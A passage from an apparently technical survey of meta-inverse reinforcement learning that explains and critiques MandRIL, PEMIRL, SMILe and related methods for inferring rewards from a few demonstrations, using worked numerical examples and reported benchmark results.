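For example, suppose that passing the vase costs the owner 0.5 but saves a minute worth 1, for a net gain of 0.5. The designer has set the value of each minute saved to 3 in all the carrying tasks. The robot varies a bonus or charge for passing the vase and correctly finds that the owner's net gain is 0.5. It then solves $3+\theta=0.5$ and concludes that passing the vase costs 2.5.

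In the carrying tasks, the two errors cancel and the robot behaves perfectly. The owner then asks it to water a plant beyond the vase, and this time the designer correctly values the job at 1. The robot calculates $1-2.5=-1.5$ and refuses, although the owner would have gone. If the designer had valued a minute at 0.2, the robot would have solved $0.2+\theta=0.5$ and concluded that passing the vase is worth 0.3. It would then go past the vase even when no task required it, which is more dangerous than refusing a job.

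More carrying tasks would only make the robot more confident of the wrong number. Held-out demonstrations from tasks with the same mistake would not reveal the error either. This is a realistic worry because a designer who writes many task rewards from one template will probably repeat the template's omissions.

Errors that differ between tasks do less damage to a method that effectively averages over them. If only one task in ten has an error of 2, the average shifts by 0.2. Amin and colleagues' algorithm is more fragile, because it discards candidates for good. With an error in the task reward, the inequality after a mistake becomes

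$$(\theta_*+e_t-c_t)\cdot(x^*-x)>\varepsilon$$

If the error's contribution $e_t\cdot(x^*-x)$ is greater than $\varepsilon$, the cut can remove the true $\theta_*$, and the limit on mistakes no longer holds. Exceeding the limit would at least be evidence that one of the robot's assumptions was false.

A learner that infers strict constraints can mistake a mild preference for a prohibition. Suppose the owner avoids the kitchen while carrying laundry because the tiled floor is noisy, and the designer's reward ignores noise. Under that reward, the kitchen route scores higher than the one the owner took, so the learner may conclude that the kitchen is forbidden. One demonstration through the kitchen in another task corrects this, because these methods treat whatever the experts do as safe. Missing a real prohibition is harder to correct. If the designer undervalues a forbidden shortcut, the robot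 gains nothing by taking it, and the learner may never discover that it is forbidden.

Kim et al. and Glazer et al. gave their learners the correct task rewards, so their experiments don't measure the effect of incorrect ones. The closest test is a driving experiment by Chou et al., in which people steered a simulated car around a box and between trees. The researchers had to assume a cost function for the drivers, and they allowed for driving up to about 10% worse than optimal. The recovered constraint had the largest error of all their experiments, but either imprecise steering or a wrong cost function could explain that.

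Lindner and colleagues' method avoids the risk by not using task rewards. It calculates the feature totals of each demonstrated policy and treats a new policy as safe if its totals are a weighted average of those. This works for constraints that limit the expected totals of linear costs, because a mixture of policies that each stay within a limit also stays within it. In a driving simulation, the method stayed safe when going straight after seeing demonstrations of only left and right turns, but it needed about 200 demonstrations to earn high rewards. It also depends on every demonstration being safe. Kim and colleagues object that a robot restricted to mixtures of past behaviour may do very badly on new tasks.

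## Learning a starting point for reward inference: MandRIL

If the designer can't write down any part of a task's reward, the source tasks have to supply knowledge in another form. *Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Ratner and colleagues, 2019) introduces MandRIL (Meta Reward and Intention Learning), which stores this knowledge in the starting weights of a reward network. MandRIL trains these weights on many source tasks so that a few gradient steps on a new task's demonstrations produce a good reward for that task.

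MandRIL's network computes rewards directly from images. A short list of handwritten features is a strong prior because it rules out every reward that depends on anything else. A network that works from pixels has no such restriction, so after three demonstrations of a detour around a vase, it may learn a reward that depends on the colour of the carpet instead. MandRIL replaces the handwritten list with a prior learned from other tasks.

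### Two loops and two sets of demonstrations

MandRIL applies a general training procedure, model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), to maximum entropy IRL. *Maximum entropy* here means that a route's probability rises exponentially with its total reward. The loss $L(\theta)$ is minus the average log-probability of the demonstrations when the network has weights $\theta$, and its gradient is

$$\nabla L(\theta)=\frac{\partial r_\theta}{\partial\theta}\,\big(\mathbb E_\theta[\mu]-\mu_D\big)$$

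Here $\mu$ lists how often a route visits each state–action pair, $\mu_D$ is its average over the demonstrations, and $\mathbb E_\theta[\mu]$ is the average the model predicts under the reward $r_\theta$. A gradient step raises the reward of a place that the owner visits more often than the model predicts. The factor $\partial r_\theta/\partial\theta$ converts this change in reward into changes to the network's weights.

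For each source task $i$, the algorithm splits the demonstrations into a training set and a held-out set. The inner step adapts the weights to the training set:

$$\phi_i=\theta-\alpha\nabla L_i^{\text{train}}(\theta)$$

The outer loop looks for the starting point whose adapted versions best explain the held-out demonstrations:

$$\min_\theta\;\sum_i L_i^{\text{held-out}}(\phi_i)$$

The loss depends on the adapted weights $\phi_i$, but the algorithm updates the starting weights $\theta$. *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (2017), which introduced MAML, describes this update as taking a gradient through a gradient. Without held-out demonstrations, a starting point from which the network merely memorises its training routes would score well.

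Most of the computation goes into the expected visits, $\mathbb E_\theta[\mu]$. To find them, the program solves the decision problem for the reward $r_\theta$ and then follows the resulting policy through the known dynamics. Each inner step changes the reward, so the program has to solve the problem again for the next step, and the outer loss requires a final solution for $r_{\phi_i}$. With three inner steps and a batch of 16 source tasks, one update of the starting point takes 64 solutions, four per task.

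### The derivative through the inner step

By the chain rule, the outer gradient for one task is

$$\nabla_\theta L^{\text{held-out}}(\phi)=(I-\alpha H)\,\nabla_\phi L^{\text{held-out}}(\phi)$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss at $\theta$. Part of $H$ comes from the curvature of the network itself. The rest comes from planning, because a change in the reward changes the best routes and therefore the expected visits. Xu and colleagues show that the derivative of the expected visits with respect to the rewards is the covariance matrix of the visits. The program thus needs to know both the solution for $r_\theta$ and how that solution responds to a change in reward.

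The formula in the paper's main text keeps only the diagonal of this derivative, which is the effect of each state's reward on visits to that same state. An exact implementation needs the whole matrix, which the appendix derives, because a state's reward also affects visits to other states. For example, a higher reward in the kitchen makes the robot cross the hall more often.

An example with one weight shows what the factor $I-\alpha H$ does. Let $\theta$ be the amount by which the detour's total reward exceeds that of the straight route. At $\theta=0$, the model gives the detour a probability of 0.5. If the owner takes the detour in the training demonstration, the gradient is $0.5-1=-0.5$, and an inner step with $\alpha=1$ moves the weight to 0.5. The detour now has probability 0.62, so if the held-out demonstration is also a detour, its gradient at the adapted weight is $-0.38$. The curvature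 at the start is 0.25, the variance of a choice between two equally likely routes, so the outer gradient is $(1-0.25)\times(-0.38)=-0.28$. The factor is below 1 because a start that fits the training demonstration better leads to a smaller inner step, so raising the start by 0.1 raises the adapted weight by only about 0.075.

Gleave and Habryka used Reptile to avoid this calculation. They describe MAML as more principled but more expensive.

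### Training on the average instead

Another way to use the source tasks, which takes less computation, is to follow their average gradient to find one set of weights that explains all the demonstrations as well as possible, and then fine-tune those weights on the new task. *On the Convergence Theory of Gradient-Based Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning Algorithms* (2019) points out that this average training finds the best weights for a learner that will not adapt, while MAML finds the best starting point for a learner that will take a few gradient steps.

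*How Does the Task Landscape Affect MAML Performance?* (Collins, Mokhtari and Shakkottai, 2020) works out the exact difference between average training and MAML for linear regression. With a single weight, task $i$ has a best value $\theta_i^*$ and a curvature $h_i$, which measures how steeply the loss rises on either side of it. Average training produces a starting point equal to the mean of the best values, weighted by $h_i$. MAML with one inner step, ignoring sampling noise, weights them by $h_i(1-\alpha h_i)^2$ instead. Because $1-\alpha h_i$ is the fraction of the distance to $\theta_i^*$ that remains after the step, tasks that adapt slowly have relatively more influence on the starting point than they do in average training.

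For example, suppose one task has curvature 1 and best value 0, another has curvature 0.2 and best value 3, and the step size is 0.9. Average training starts at 0.5. MAML starts at 2.79, near the second task's best value, because one step closes 90% of the gap in the first task but only 18% in the second. After that step, the total loss is 0.42 when starting from 0.5 and 0.04 when starting from 2.79.

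But if all tasks have the same curvature, both methods choose the same starting point. Collins and colleagues prove that MAML's advantage in their setting is large only if some tasks are much slower to learn than others and the slow tasks' best values are close together and far from those of the fast tasks.

A neural network adds another difference, because many settings of its weights give the same reward but respond differently to a gradient step. Suppose a reward weight $w=uv$ is the product of two network weights, and half the owners want $w=2$ while half want $w=-2$. The average squared loss is lowest at $w=0$, so any start with $u=0$ minimizes it, whatever $v$ is. MAML's objective depends on $v$ because it measures the loss after the gradient step. With a loss of $\tfrac12(uv-w^*)^2$ and a step size of 0.1, one step from $u=0$ and $v=1$ moves $w$ only to 0.2 or −0.2, while one step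 from $u=0$ and $v=\sqrt{10}$ moves it to exactly 2 or −2.

### In what sense a starting point is a prior

*Recasting Gradient-Based Meta-Learning as Hierarchical Bayes* (Grant, Finn and colleagues, 2018) interprets MAML as a form of empirical Bayes. The outer loop estimates the mean of a shared prior, and the inner loop approximates the most probable parameter values for each task.

This is exact when the loss is quadratic. Suppose the new demonstrations fit best at $\phi^*$ and the loss has curvature $h$. A gradient step of size $a$ multiplies the distance to $\phi^*$ by $1-ah$, so after $k$ steps

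$$\phi_k=(1-ah)^k\,\theta+\big(1-(1-ah)^k\big)\,\phi^*$$

This is the partial-pooling formula, with the starting point as the group mean and $(1-ah)^k$ as the shrinkage factor. At $ah=0.1$, the factor is 90% after one step and 12% after twenty. Stopping early therefore has the same effect as a Gaussian prior centred on the start, whose variance is

$$q=\frac{(1-ah)^{-k}-1}{h}$$

With $h=1$ and $a=0.1$, the variance is 0.11 after one step and 7.2 after twenty, so more steps correspond to a weaker prior. Xu and colleagues trained MandRIL with a few inner steps but found that performance on new tasks kept improving with up to 20 steps. In terms of this formula, they optimised the prior's mean at one variance and then used a much larger variance on new tasks.

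The variance also depends on $h$, which comes from the new demonstrations, whereas a designer using Bayes' rule fixes the prior before seeing them. MandRIL averages visits over demonstrations, so more data reduces the prior's influence only if the user also takes more steps, as in the earlier gradient-step example. Seven steps of size 0.2 would move the five-homes estimate from 1 to 2.58, almost exactly the Bayesian answer for sixteen demonstrations.

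Where the demonstrations contain no information, $h=0$ and the factor is 1 for any number of steps. For the owner who recorded every run in an empty flat, the covariance of the feature for closeness to guests is zero. The gradient and curvature for its weight are therefore also zero, and the weight keeps its starting value. Full Bayesian inference would also leave this weight at its prior mean, but would give the uncertainty in that value, while MandRIL returns a single number.

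### Where this reading breaks down

Xu and colleagues call the Gaussian interpretation a coarse approximation for a deep network and think the adapted weights are unlikely to be the peak of a posterior. The loss is not quadratic, and distances between weights are a poor measure of differences between rewards. The example with $u$ and $v$ shows that the starting point also affects how far a step can move the reward, so it sets something like the width of the prior as well as its mean.

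Combinations of network weights that the demonstrations don't inform are protected from change, but the reward can still change in situations the demonstrations don't cover. If one part of the network responds to both people and vases, demonstrations about the vase also change the reward near people, even though the owner showed nothing about people. This can help if the two preferences go together, but it can also overwrite a correct starting value without evidence.

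Some weights also move much more than others during adaptation. In *Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?*, Raghu, Raghu and colleagues (2019) used MAML to train networks to classify images from one or five examples per class. When they then let only the last layer adapt to new tasks, accuracy fell only from 46.9% to 46.3% with one example and from 63.1% to 61.0% with five. A version restricted in the same way during training performed at least as well as MAML on two of three simulated control tasks and about equally well on the third. Much of what these networks share across tasks is therefore a fixed set of features, which a Gaussian with similar width in every direction describes badly.

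This may not carry over fully to MandRIL. In image classification, the last layer has to change because the same output stands for a dog in one task and an aeroplane in another, whereas a reward network has a single output that means the same thing in every task. Where a method mostly reuses features, that could be a weakness on unfamiliar tasks. *Meta-ticket* (2022) reports that a variant of MAML whose features changed more did better on data sets unlike its training data.

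The Bayesian reading of MAML is more useful for explaining how the method behaves than for improving it. Grant and colleagues used the reading to add an estimate of the uncertainty in the adapted weights. Accuracy on one-example image classification rose from 48.7% to 49.4%, well within the margin of error of about 1.8 points, while training time rose from five hours to nine.

### SpriteWorld

The first test of MandRIL was SpriteWorld, a set of navigation tasks seen from above. Each map has a grid of 400 cells and three objects drawn from 100 images, or sprites, from the game *StarCraft*. One object is the goal and the other two are obstacles. Crossing an obstacle carries a penalty of 8, compared with 2 for grass and 1 for dirt. The network has to infer the reward of every cell from an 80-by-80-pixel picture.

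Xu and colleagues trained on 1,000 maps and tested on 32. For each new task, the learner received demonstrations on one map and had to navigate a second map with the same objects in different places, so a network that had memorised the demonstrated route would fail. They measured performance by the expected value difference.

- With fewer than ten demonstrations, MandRIL did substantially better than every alternative. The others fitted the demonstrated map well but generalised poorly to the rearranged one.
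- With 20 or more, a network trained from scratch on the new task caught up. None of the other alternatives did.
- With sprites that had not appeared in training, MandRIL still had the lowest loss.

The tasks suit a shared starting point because terrain and obstacle costs are the same in all of them, so new demonstrations mainly have to show which object is the goal. The unseen sprites tested new appearances under the same rules, not new kinds of preference. Xu and colleagues also used the true costs to compute the optimal policy and its state visits for the source tasks, which gave cleaner information than a handful of recorded runs would.

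Pretraining on the average gradient performed worse than starting from random weights. This is *negative transfer*, in which data from other tasks worsens performance on a task. Pretraining on a single source task did about as well as a random start, so the harm appeared when the network had to fit all the tasks at once.

A likely reason is that the tasks' rewards conflict. A sprite that is the goal in one task is an obstacle in others, and since each map has two obstacles for every goal, a network without information about the current task learns to avoid sprites in general. Training on the new demonstrations then has to undo that aversion before the robot will move toward the goal. Raghu and colleagues found something similar in image classification. With one example per class, features from a network trained on all tasks together, with no task-specific part, gave 26.5% accuracy, compared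 with 32.9% for random weights and 48.4% for MAML training.

### Errands in simulated houses

The second test used first-person views in simulated houses. In navigation tasks, the robot had to reach an object or a room. In pick-and-place tasks, it had to move an object somewhere else, such as a cup to the bedroom. The network received four images covering the full view around the robot, already labelled with 61 classes of object, so it did not have to learn to recognise objects.

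There were 1,004 source tasks, 236 test tasks in the same houses with new combinations of objects and places, and 173 tasks in unseen houses. Each new task came with five demonstrations. The robot began every run with 30 random moves, because from a fixed starting place it could have succeeded by repeating a demonstration. The table gives success rates averaged over three training runs.

| Method | Test: pick-and-place | Test: navigation | Unseen houses: pick-and-place | Unseen houses: navigation |
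|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the demonstrations | 0.4% | 8.2% | 3.7% | 12.0% |
| Average-gradient pretraining | 37.3% | 83.7% | 38.3% | 89.7% |
| Training from scratch | 42.4% | 87.9% | 48.1% | 89.9% |
| MandRIL | 52.3% | 90.7% | 56.3% | 91.0% |
| MandRIL before adaptation | 6.0% | 35.3% | 4.3% | 34.6% |

MandRIL's gain over training from scratch is substantial for pick-and-place, at 10 points on the test tasks and 8 in unseen houses. The gain is small in navigation, where 2.8 points on the test tasks amount to about three tasks out of roughly 119, and the paper gives no error bars for this table. Training from scratch does well here because planning exposes the network to every view in the house, more than 2,000 images on average, even though only five routes show what the owner wants.

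The paper also reports combined success rates for MandRIL of 77.3% on the test tasks and 82.6% in unseen houses, but neither is consistent with the separate rates it combines. Weighting those rates by the mix of tasks implied by the other rows gives about 71.7% and 79.9%. This cuts MandRIL's overall lead over training from scratch from 12 points to 6 on the test tasks, and from 6 to 3 in unseen houses.

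Average-gradient pretraining again did worse than no pretraining in all four columns, though by only 0.2 points for navigation in unseen houses. Pretraining on the same source tasks therefore helped or harmed the learner depending on the training objective.

The last row shows how little MandRIL's starting reward resembles a typical owner's reward. In the five-homes example, the group mean is the best estimate for a home with no demonstrations. MandRIL's starting reward, by contrast, leads to success on 6% of pick-and-place tasks, and in one example that Xu and colleagues plotted, it showed no sign of the task's two stages, fetching and carrying. It is useful because of how it responds to demonstrations, so a robot should not act on it before receiving any.

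### Known dynamics and familiar tasks

MandRIL plans exactly, so it requires a finite, manageable set of states and a model of how every action changes the state. Gleave and Habryka, who worked on the problem at the same time, saw this as the main difference between the two projects. Their adversarial method avoided both requirements but failed on the harder version of mountain car.

A later method, *In-Trajectory Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Zhu, 2024), updates a reward while a demonstration is still in progress. It estimates the gradient from simulated runs, so it can handle continuous states. It also makes the prior explicit by penalising the squared distance from meta-learned weights $\bar\theta$, with a user-set strength $\lambda$, rather than relying on early stopping alone.

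In one test, a simulated running robot had to match a target speed, and the learner saw a single demonstration. The method scored −215 with the penalty and −387 without it, while the demonstrator scored −182 (higher is better). With stock-trading data, the method earned 387 with the penalty and 257 without it, while the simulated investor earned 403.

These gains are large, but the new tasks' target speeds lay between 1.5 and 2, near the middle of the source tasks' range of 0 to 3. The traders' risk thresholds were also in the middle of their source range. Pulling estimates towards the centre does the least harm for such tasks. Liu and Zhu add the penalty at every observed step, discounted at the same rate as the evidence, so the prior does not lose influence relative to the data as the demonstration continues.

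Both methods need a working environment for every source task, because training involves planning or acting in each one. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Generalize and Guide*, object that this is often impractical. For example, a company might have recordings of robots cleaning many differently furnished homes but be unable to recreate those homes. Their method uses existing recordings of the source tasks and interacts only with the new task's environment. It averaged an 81.2% success rate across nine simulated tasks, but they did not compare it with MandRIL.

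In SpriteWorld, the simulated houses, and Liu and Zhu's running-robot and stock-trading tests, the new tasks fall within the range that the source tasks cover, or differ from them only in appearance or layout. The quadratic formula suggests that the same number of steps would leave a larger error outside that range. With $ah=0.1$, twenty steps reduce a gap of 2 between the starting point and an owner's true weight to 0.24, but reduce a gap of 10 only to 1.2. Reducing the larger gap to 0.24 would take 36 steps. Someone who fixes the number of steps by testing on typical owners will therefore stop too early for an unusual one, even if that owner's demonstrations are perfectly clear.

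## Inferring the task from one demonstration: PEMIRL and later methods

MandRIL has to plan again for every gradient step on a new task, which requires a model of the dynamics, and it needs source demonstrations sorted by task. *Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Context Variables* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2019) introduces PEMIRL (Probabilistic Embeddings for Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning), which avoids these requirements. A neural network estimates the task from one demonstration, and this estimate determines the reward.

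PEMIRL describes each task by a short vector $m$, called a latent variable because nobody observes it. For a robot that pushes a mug to different places, $m$ might encode the place. Three networks use it, and all tasks share them:

- The reward network $f(s,a,m)$ gives the reward of an action in task $m$.
- The policy $\pi(a\mid s,m)$ chooses actions for task $m$.
- The inference network $q(m\mid x)$ turns a run $x$ into a probability distribution over $m$. A run is a sequence of states and actions, produced by either a demonstrator or the policy.

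The shared prior is the set of rewards that $f$ can produce as $m$ varies, together with how common each $m$ is. If $m$ is three numbers, tasks can differ in only three independent ways. If $m$ could take only a few values, it would act as a group label, as in the clustering methods. A continuous $m$ also allows tasks that lie between the source tasks.

The demonstrations need no task labels, because PEMIRL computes $m$ separately for each one. If the inference network works, demonstrations of the same task get similar values of $m$.

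### Why the reward could ignore the latent variable

Suppose again that half the owners want the robot to pass the hall table on the left and half on the right. If $q$ outputs a random $m$ whatever the route, using $m$ does not improve the reward network's fit. A reward that values both sides equally reproduces the even mix of routes in the source demonstrations. This model fits the pooled data perfectly, but it is useless for a new owner because it predicts each side with probability 50% after any demonstration.

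To rule out this solution, Yu and colleagues maximise the mutual information between $m$ and the runs that the reward produces:

$$I(m;x)=\mathbb E\big[\log p_f(m\mid x)-\log p(m)\big]$$

Here $p(m)$ is the distribution of tasks, and $p_f(m\mid x)$ is the exact posterior over $m$ given a run $x$ generated from the reward $f(\cdot,m)$. The mutual information measures how much a run reveals about $m$. With two equally likely values of $m$, it is zero if both lead to the same mix of routes, and $\ln 2\approx0.69$ if each always leads to its own side of the table.

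The exact posterior is too expensive to compute, so $q$ has to approximate it. Yu and colleagues therefore add a penalty for the divergence between the two, and the unknown posterior cancels:

$$-I(m;x)+\mathbb E\Big[\log\frac{p_f(m\mid x)}{q(m\mid x)}\Big]=\mathbb E\big[\log p(m)-\log q(m\mid x)\big]$$

They treat the $\log p(m)$ term as a constant and drop it. They then maximise the remaining term, $\mathbb E[\log q(m\mid x)]$, which is the average log probability that the inference network assigns to the $m$ behind each generated run. They add this term to the usual objective of making the demonstrations probable.

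The score changes the reward as well as the inference network. Suppose runs with $m=1$ currently go left 60% of the time and runs with $m=2$ go left 40% of the time. With $m=1$, a left run scores $\ln0.6=-0.51$ and a right run scores $\ln0.4=-0.92$. The gradient raises the reward of runs that score above the average for their $m$, so it favours left for $m=1$ and right for $m=2$. If both values of $m$ led to an even split, the scores would be equal and the gradient would be zero. The term can therefore only amplify an existing difference. In the experiments, that difference could come from $q$, which Yu and colleagues pretrained as part of an imitation learner that uses $m$ to predict the demonstrator's actions.

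Because the score omits $\log p(m)$, it can rise without $m$ carrying more information about the task. The algorithm samples $m$ by applying $q$ to demonstrations, since $p(m)$ is unknown, so the distribution of $m$ changes as $q$ changes. Suppose $q$ shrinks every $m$ to a tenth of its size, and the reward and policy networks multiply their input by ten to compensate. Behaviour and mutual information stay the same, but the score rises by $\ln10\approx2.3$ for each number in $m$.

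### The adversarial step

The maximum entropy model calculates a run's probability by dividing the exponential of its total reward by a normalising constant, the sum of these exponentials over every possible run. A robot with four possible moves at each step has about a million runs of ten steps and about $10^{60}$ runs of a hundred. For a robot arm that moves continuously, the sum becomes an integral that nobody can compute.

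PEMIRL avoids the constant by using adversarial IRL. Its discriminator, which distinguishes demonstrators' actions from the policy's, has the same form as in Glazer and colleagues' method, with $m$ as an input in place of the known task reward:

$$D(s,a,m)=\frac{\exp f(s,a,m)}{\exp f(s,a,m)+\pi(a\mid s,m)}$$

Suppose demonstrators take the detour 73% of the time in some state and the policy takes it 50% of the time. If both reach this state equally often, the most accurate output for the detour is $0.73/(0.73+0.5)=0.59$, which requires $\exp f=0.73$. The reward network thus learns the demonstrators' probabilities by comparison with the policy's known probabilities, without summing over runs.

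At the end of training, $f$ is the log-probability of the demonstrator's action, which depends on where that action leads in the training environment. To separate the goal from the environment, Yu and colleagues build the network as $f=r(s,m)+\gamma h(s',m)-h(s,m)$. The $h$ terms telescope, as described in the discussion of what demonstrations leave open, so they don't affect which policy is best, even in a new environment.

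Each round of training has six steps:

1. Draw two batches of unlabelled demonstrations.
2. Use $q$ to sample an $m$ for each demonstration in the first batch.
3. Run the policy with each of these values, keeping $m$ fixed throughout the run.
4. Update $q$ to recover $m$ more accurately from the policy's runs.
5. Update the reward network, both to make $m$ easier to recover and to distinguish the second batch of demonstrations from the policy's runs.
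6. Update the policy by reinforcement learning, using $f-\log\pi$ as its reward.

Yu and colleagues prove that, in a deterministic environment, a policy trained to optimality on the current reward generates runs with exactly the model's probabilities. The policy can then supply the samples for steps 4 and 5. In practice, each round improves the policy only a little, so the samples are approximate.

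### Paying for inference in advance

To apply Bayes' rule to a new demonstration, the robot would have to compare many values of $m$ and work out how probable each makes the demonstration, which means solving a decision problem for each value. PEMIRL's inference network infers $m$ in a single pass. This is *amortised inference*, in which the computation needed to learn how to update is done during training and the result is reused for every later task.

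The five-homes example shows what such a network learns. Suppose we simulate many homes whose true weights have mean 1 and variance 0.25, add noise of variance 1 to get an estimate $y$ for each, and fit a line that predicts the true weight from $y$. The best line is $0.8+0.2y$, which turns an estimate of 3 into 1.4, as Bayes' rule does. The shared prior is now built into the numbers 0.8 and 0.2, but they are correct only for one demonstration per home. For the average of sixteen demonstrations, the best line is $0.2+0.8y$, so a network trained on single demonstrations would rely far too little on that average.

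Training PEMIRL took 32 million simulated steps and about two hours on its simplest test problem, and 13.8 million steps and about 40 hours on a simulated four-legged robot. Inferring $m$ for a new task then takes little computation, but training a new policy on the inferred reward took 5.4 and 18 million steps in two altered environments, compared with 4 and 15 million with the true reward. The low-rank methods in the next section need no simulator.

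### Imitation and retraining

Yu and colleagues tested PEMIRL in four simulations. In Point-Maze, a point moves round a barrier to a goal. The Ant walks forwards or backwards, the Sweeper sweeps an object to a goal, and the Sawyer Pusher, a robot arm, pushes a mug. All but the Ant had 100 source tasks and 30 test tasks each, with different goals. The Ant had only two tasks in all, so it can't show how well a method handles a new one.

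In the first comparison, each method received one demonstration and ran its policy without further training. AIRL here is adversarial IRL without $m$. Meta-IL infers $m$ and copies the demonstrated actions, and Meta-InfoGAIL adds a discriminator but no separate reward. The table shows average returns, where higher is better.

| Method | Point-Maze | Ant | Sweeper | Sawyer Pusher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
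| Expert | −5.2 | 968.8 | −50.9 | −23.4 |
| AIRL | −18.2 | 127.6 | −152.8 | −51.6 |
| Meta-IL | −6.7 | 218.5 | −89.0 | −28.1 |
| Meta-InfoGAIL | −7.7 | 871.9 | −87.1 | −27.6 |
| PEMIRL | −7.4 | 846.2 | −74.2 | −27.2 |

The latent variable clearly matters, since AIRL, which lacks one, learned an average of the tasks and did badly in every environment. Learning a reward made much less difference, since PEMIRL was clearly ahead of Meta-InfoGAIL, which doesn't learn one, only on the Sweeper. A designer who just wants the robot to repeat the demonstrated behavior in the same environment therefore gains little from learning a reward.

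In the second comparison, Yu and colleagues changed the environment after the demonstration. They moved the maze's barrier to the other side, and they shortened and disabled the Ant's front legs.

| Method | Moved barrier | Disabled Ant |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-IL policy, no retraining | −28.6 | −27.9 |
| PEMIRL policy, no retraining | −28.9 | −46.8 |
| New policy trained on AIRL's reward | −29.1 | −76.2 |
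| New policy trained on Meta-InfoGAIL's discriminator | −29.7 | −38.7 |
| New policy trained on PEMIRL's reward | −9.0 | 152.6 |
| Expert | −5.4 | 331.2 |

This is Russell's case for IRL. PEMIRL's own policy failed along with the other copied policies. The fairest comparison is between the three retrained policies, because the copied ones were not trained in the new environment. Only PEMIRL's reward was good enough to learn from, although the disabled Ant earned less than half of the expert's return.

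Without the mutual-information term, retraining in the altered maze scored −39.2, compared with −14.1 for the full method. This was worse than AIRL's −29.1, so having an $m$ that training doesn't tie to behaviour may be worse than having no $m$. Yu and colleagues don't explain why the full method scored −14.1 in this test and −9.0 in the main one. The difference is several times the reported spread between runs, but both scores are far better than those of the alternatives.

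### Taxis and Arctic ships

The tasks in these simulations were made to differ, but a designer working with recordings of real people has to find out whether there are any hidden differences.

*Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games via Probabilistic Context Variables* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) extends PEMIRL to large populations whose members affect one another, and applies it to New York taxi records with two types of driver. In one setting, the learned policy raised drivers' average profit by 2.8% while serving 0.4% fewer passengers. But the formula used to calculate these profits depended on the inferred driver type, so the result doesn't show that the two types match real differences in what drivers want.

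*Does Latent Context Help?* (Vaidheeswaran, Jayakody and colleagues, 2026) reports a stricter test, using 3,186 voyages by 202 cargo ships and tankers in the Canadian Arctic. It compared a version of PEMIRL, which inferred an $m$ for each ship from three of its voyages, with the same model without $m$. Adding $m$ lowered the probability the model gave to the actual moves of unfamiliar ships by 16.5% on average. New policies trained on either reward reached their destinations about 59% of the time.

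Changing the latent variable $m$ changed the reward considerably, but $m$ mostly repeated information the model already had about each ship. A linear function of $m$ explained 63% of the variation in nine recorded ship characteristics. The model without $m$ still performed better after Vaidheeswaran and colleagues removed those characteristics from the data. Much of the apparent difference between ships came from the routes they sailed.

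If owners don't differ in hidden ways, a hierarchical Bayesian model can learn to pool them almost completely. PEMIRL's mutual-information term instead rewards the model for making behaviour depend on $m$ whether or not the tasks differ, which may be part of why adding $m$ did harm here. However, the study could have missed differences between owners, because the ships differed most in speed and the model chose only directions.

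Vaidheeswaran and colleagues also ran the original PEMIRL code. It predicted the ships' moves better than their own version did, but its training objective includes some direct imitation, and its predictions were no better than plain copying. New policies trained on its reward reached their destinations in 35% of voyages on average, with large differences between training runs. The variance of $q$ collapsed during training, as one might expect if nothing in the score fixes the scale of $m$. A form of adversarial IRL with no $m$ and a separate reward for each state reached the destination in 81% of voyages. The design of the reward network therefore mattered more in this problem than whether it had a latent variable.

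### SMILe

*SMILe* (Ghasemipour, Gu and Zemel, 2019) gives the demonstrations to the discriminator and policy more directly. An encoder turns one or more demonstrations into a vector, and the discriminator uses it to classify whether an action fits the demonstrated task. SMILe needs demonstrations grouped by task because it pairs the encoded demonstrations with actions from other runs of the same task.

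SMILe has no mutual-information term. It trains its encoder on the discriminator's errors. A discriminator with information about the task can detect when the policy is doing the wrong one, so this training pushes the encoder to describe the task. In PEMIRL, the discriminator's errors train only the reward network. SMILe also reuses old runs of the policy, which reduces the amount of simulation, and it can learn from demonstrations that show states but not actions. It produces a policy, and the experiments did not test whether its discriminator could train a new one.

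In one test, a simulated two-legged runner had to match the speed in a demonstration. The source tasks used target speeds from 0 to 3 in steps of 0.1, and the test speeds were halfway between those values. With four demonstrations per source task, SMILe missed the target speed by 0.18 on average, while copying with the same encoder missed by 0.93. With 64 demonstrations per source task, the errors fell to 0.10 and 0.47.

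SMILe does much better than copying, but every test speed was only 0.05 from a source speed. A policy that recognised the nearest source task and ran at exactly that speed would have beaten SMILe. A reviewer in NeurIPS's published reviews of *SMILe* (2019) described the method as "AIRL with conditioning" and asked for tests outside the range of the source tasks.

Another experiment required the encoder to combine several demonstrations. An ant saw two vectors and had to walk to one of two places, depending on a classification rule. It was given up to eight demonstrations and could learn the rule only from them. SMILe chose correctly 68% of the time, while copying did no better than chance, at 50%. So the encoder combined evidence, but not very well. With the runner, however, additional demonstrations of a new task made little difference.

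### Sharing skills as well as tasks

A single vector for the whole run helps little with a job that has several stages. In *Multi-task Hierarchical Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Tamboli and colleagues (2023) add a second latent variable for the skill in use at each step. In a simulated kitchen, the task variable determines the order of four jobs, such as moving the kettle and opening the microwave, and the skills are the movements that different orders share. A demonstration of any task can therefore help train skills that other tasks use.

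Like PEMIRL, MH-AIRL needs no labels. It alternates between inferring the task and skills behind each demonstration and updating the policy, and it rewards the policy for behaviour from which both can be inferred. In the kitchen environment, it scored 353 out of 400 with the task variable and 84 without it. In the ant environment, it scored 1,531 with the variable and 534 without it. MH-AIRL also beat PEMIRL and SMILe in all four test environments, by the widest margins in the kitchen and ant environments.

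In those tests, however, Chen and colleagues gave the policy the value of the task variable, so the scores measure how well it performs a known task, not how well it infers one from a demonstration. They also say that policies like PEMIRL's and SMILe's don't transfer to tasks outside the source distribution, so they reuse only the skills. Movements learned in an open area sped up learning in two new mazes, but the designer supplied the reward in the mazes.

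### Recognising expert behaviour and measuring distance from it

PEMIRL, SMILe and MH-AIRL all train by interacting with the source tasks' environments. Liu and Zhang's method needs only recordings of those tasks. It replaces the latent variable with a discriminator $d$ that directly compares a demonstration with a state–action pair and estimates the probability that the pair is expert behaviour for the demonstrated task. The discriminator is trained with pairs from the same task as positive examples, and pairs from other tasks and from the current policy as negative ones.

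A discriminator gives little guidance to a robot that has strayed far from anything an expert did, since every nearby action looks equally wrong. Liu and Zhang therefore also learn a function $p(s)$ that estimates how many steps away the nearest expert state is. Training pushes $p$ as high as possible on states the policy visits, subject to two constraints:

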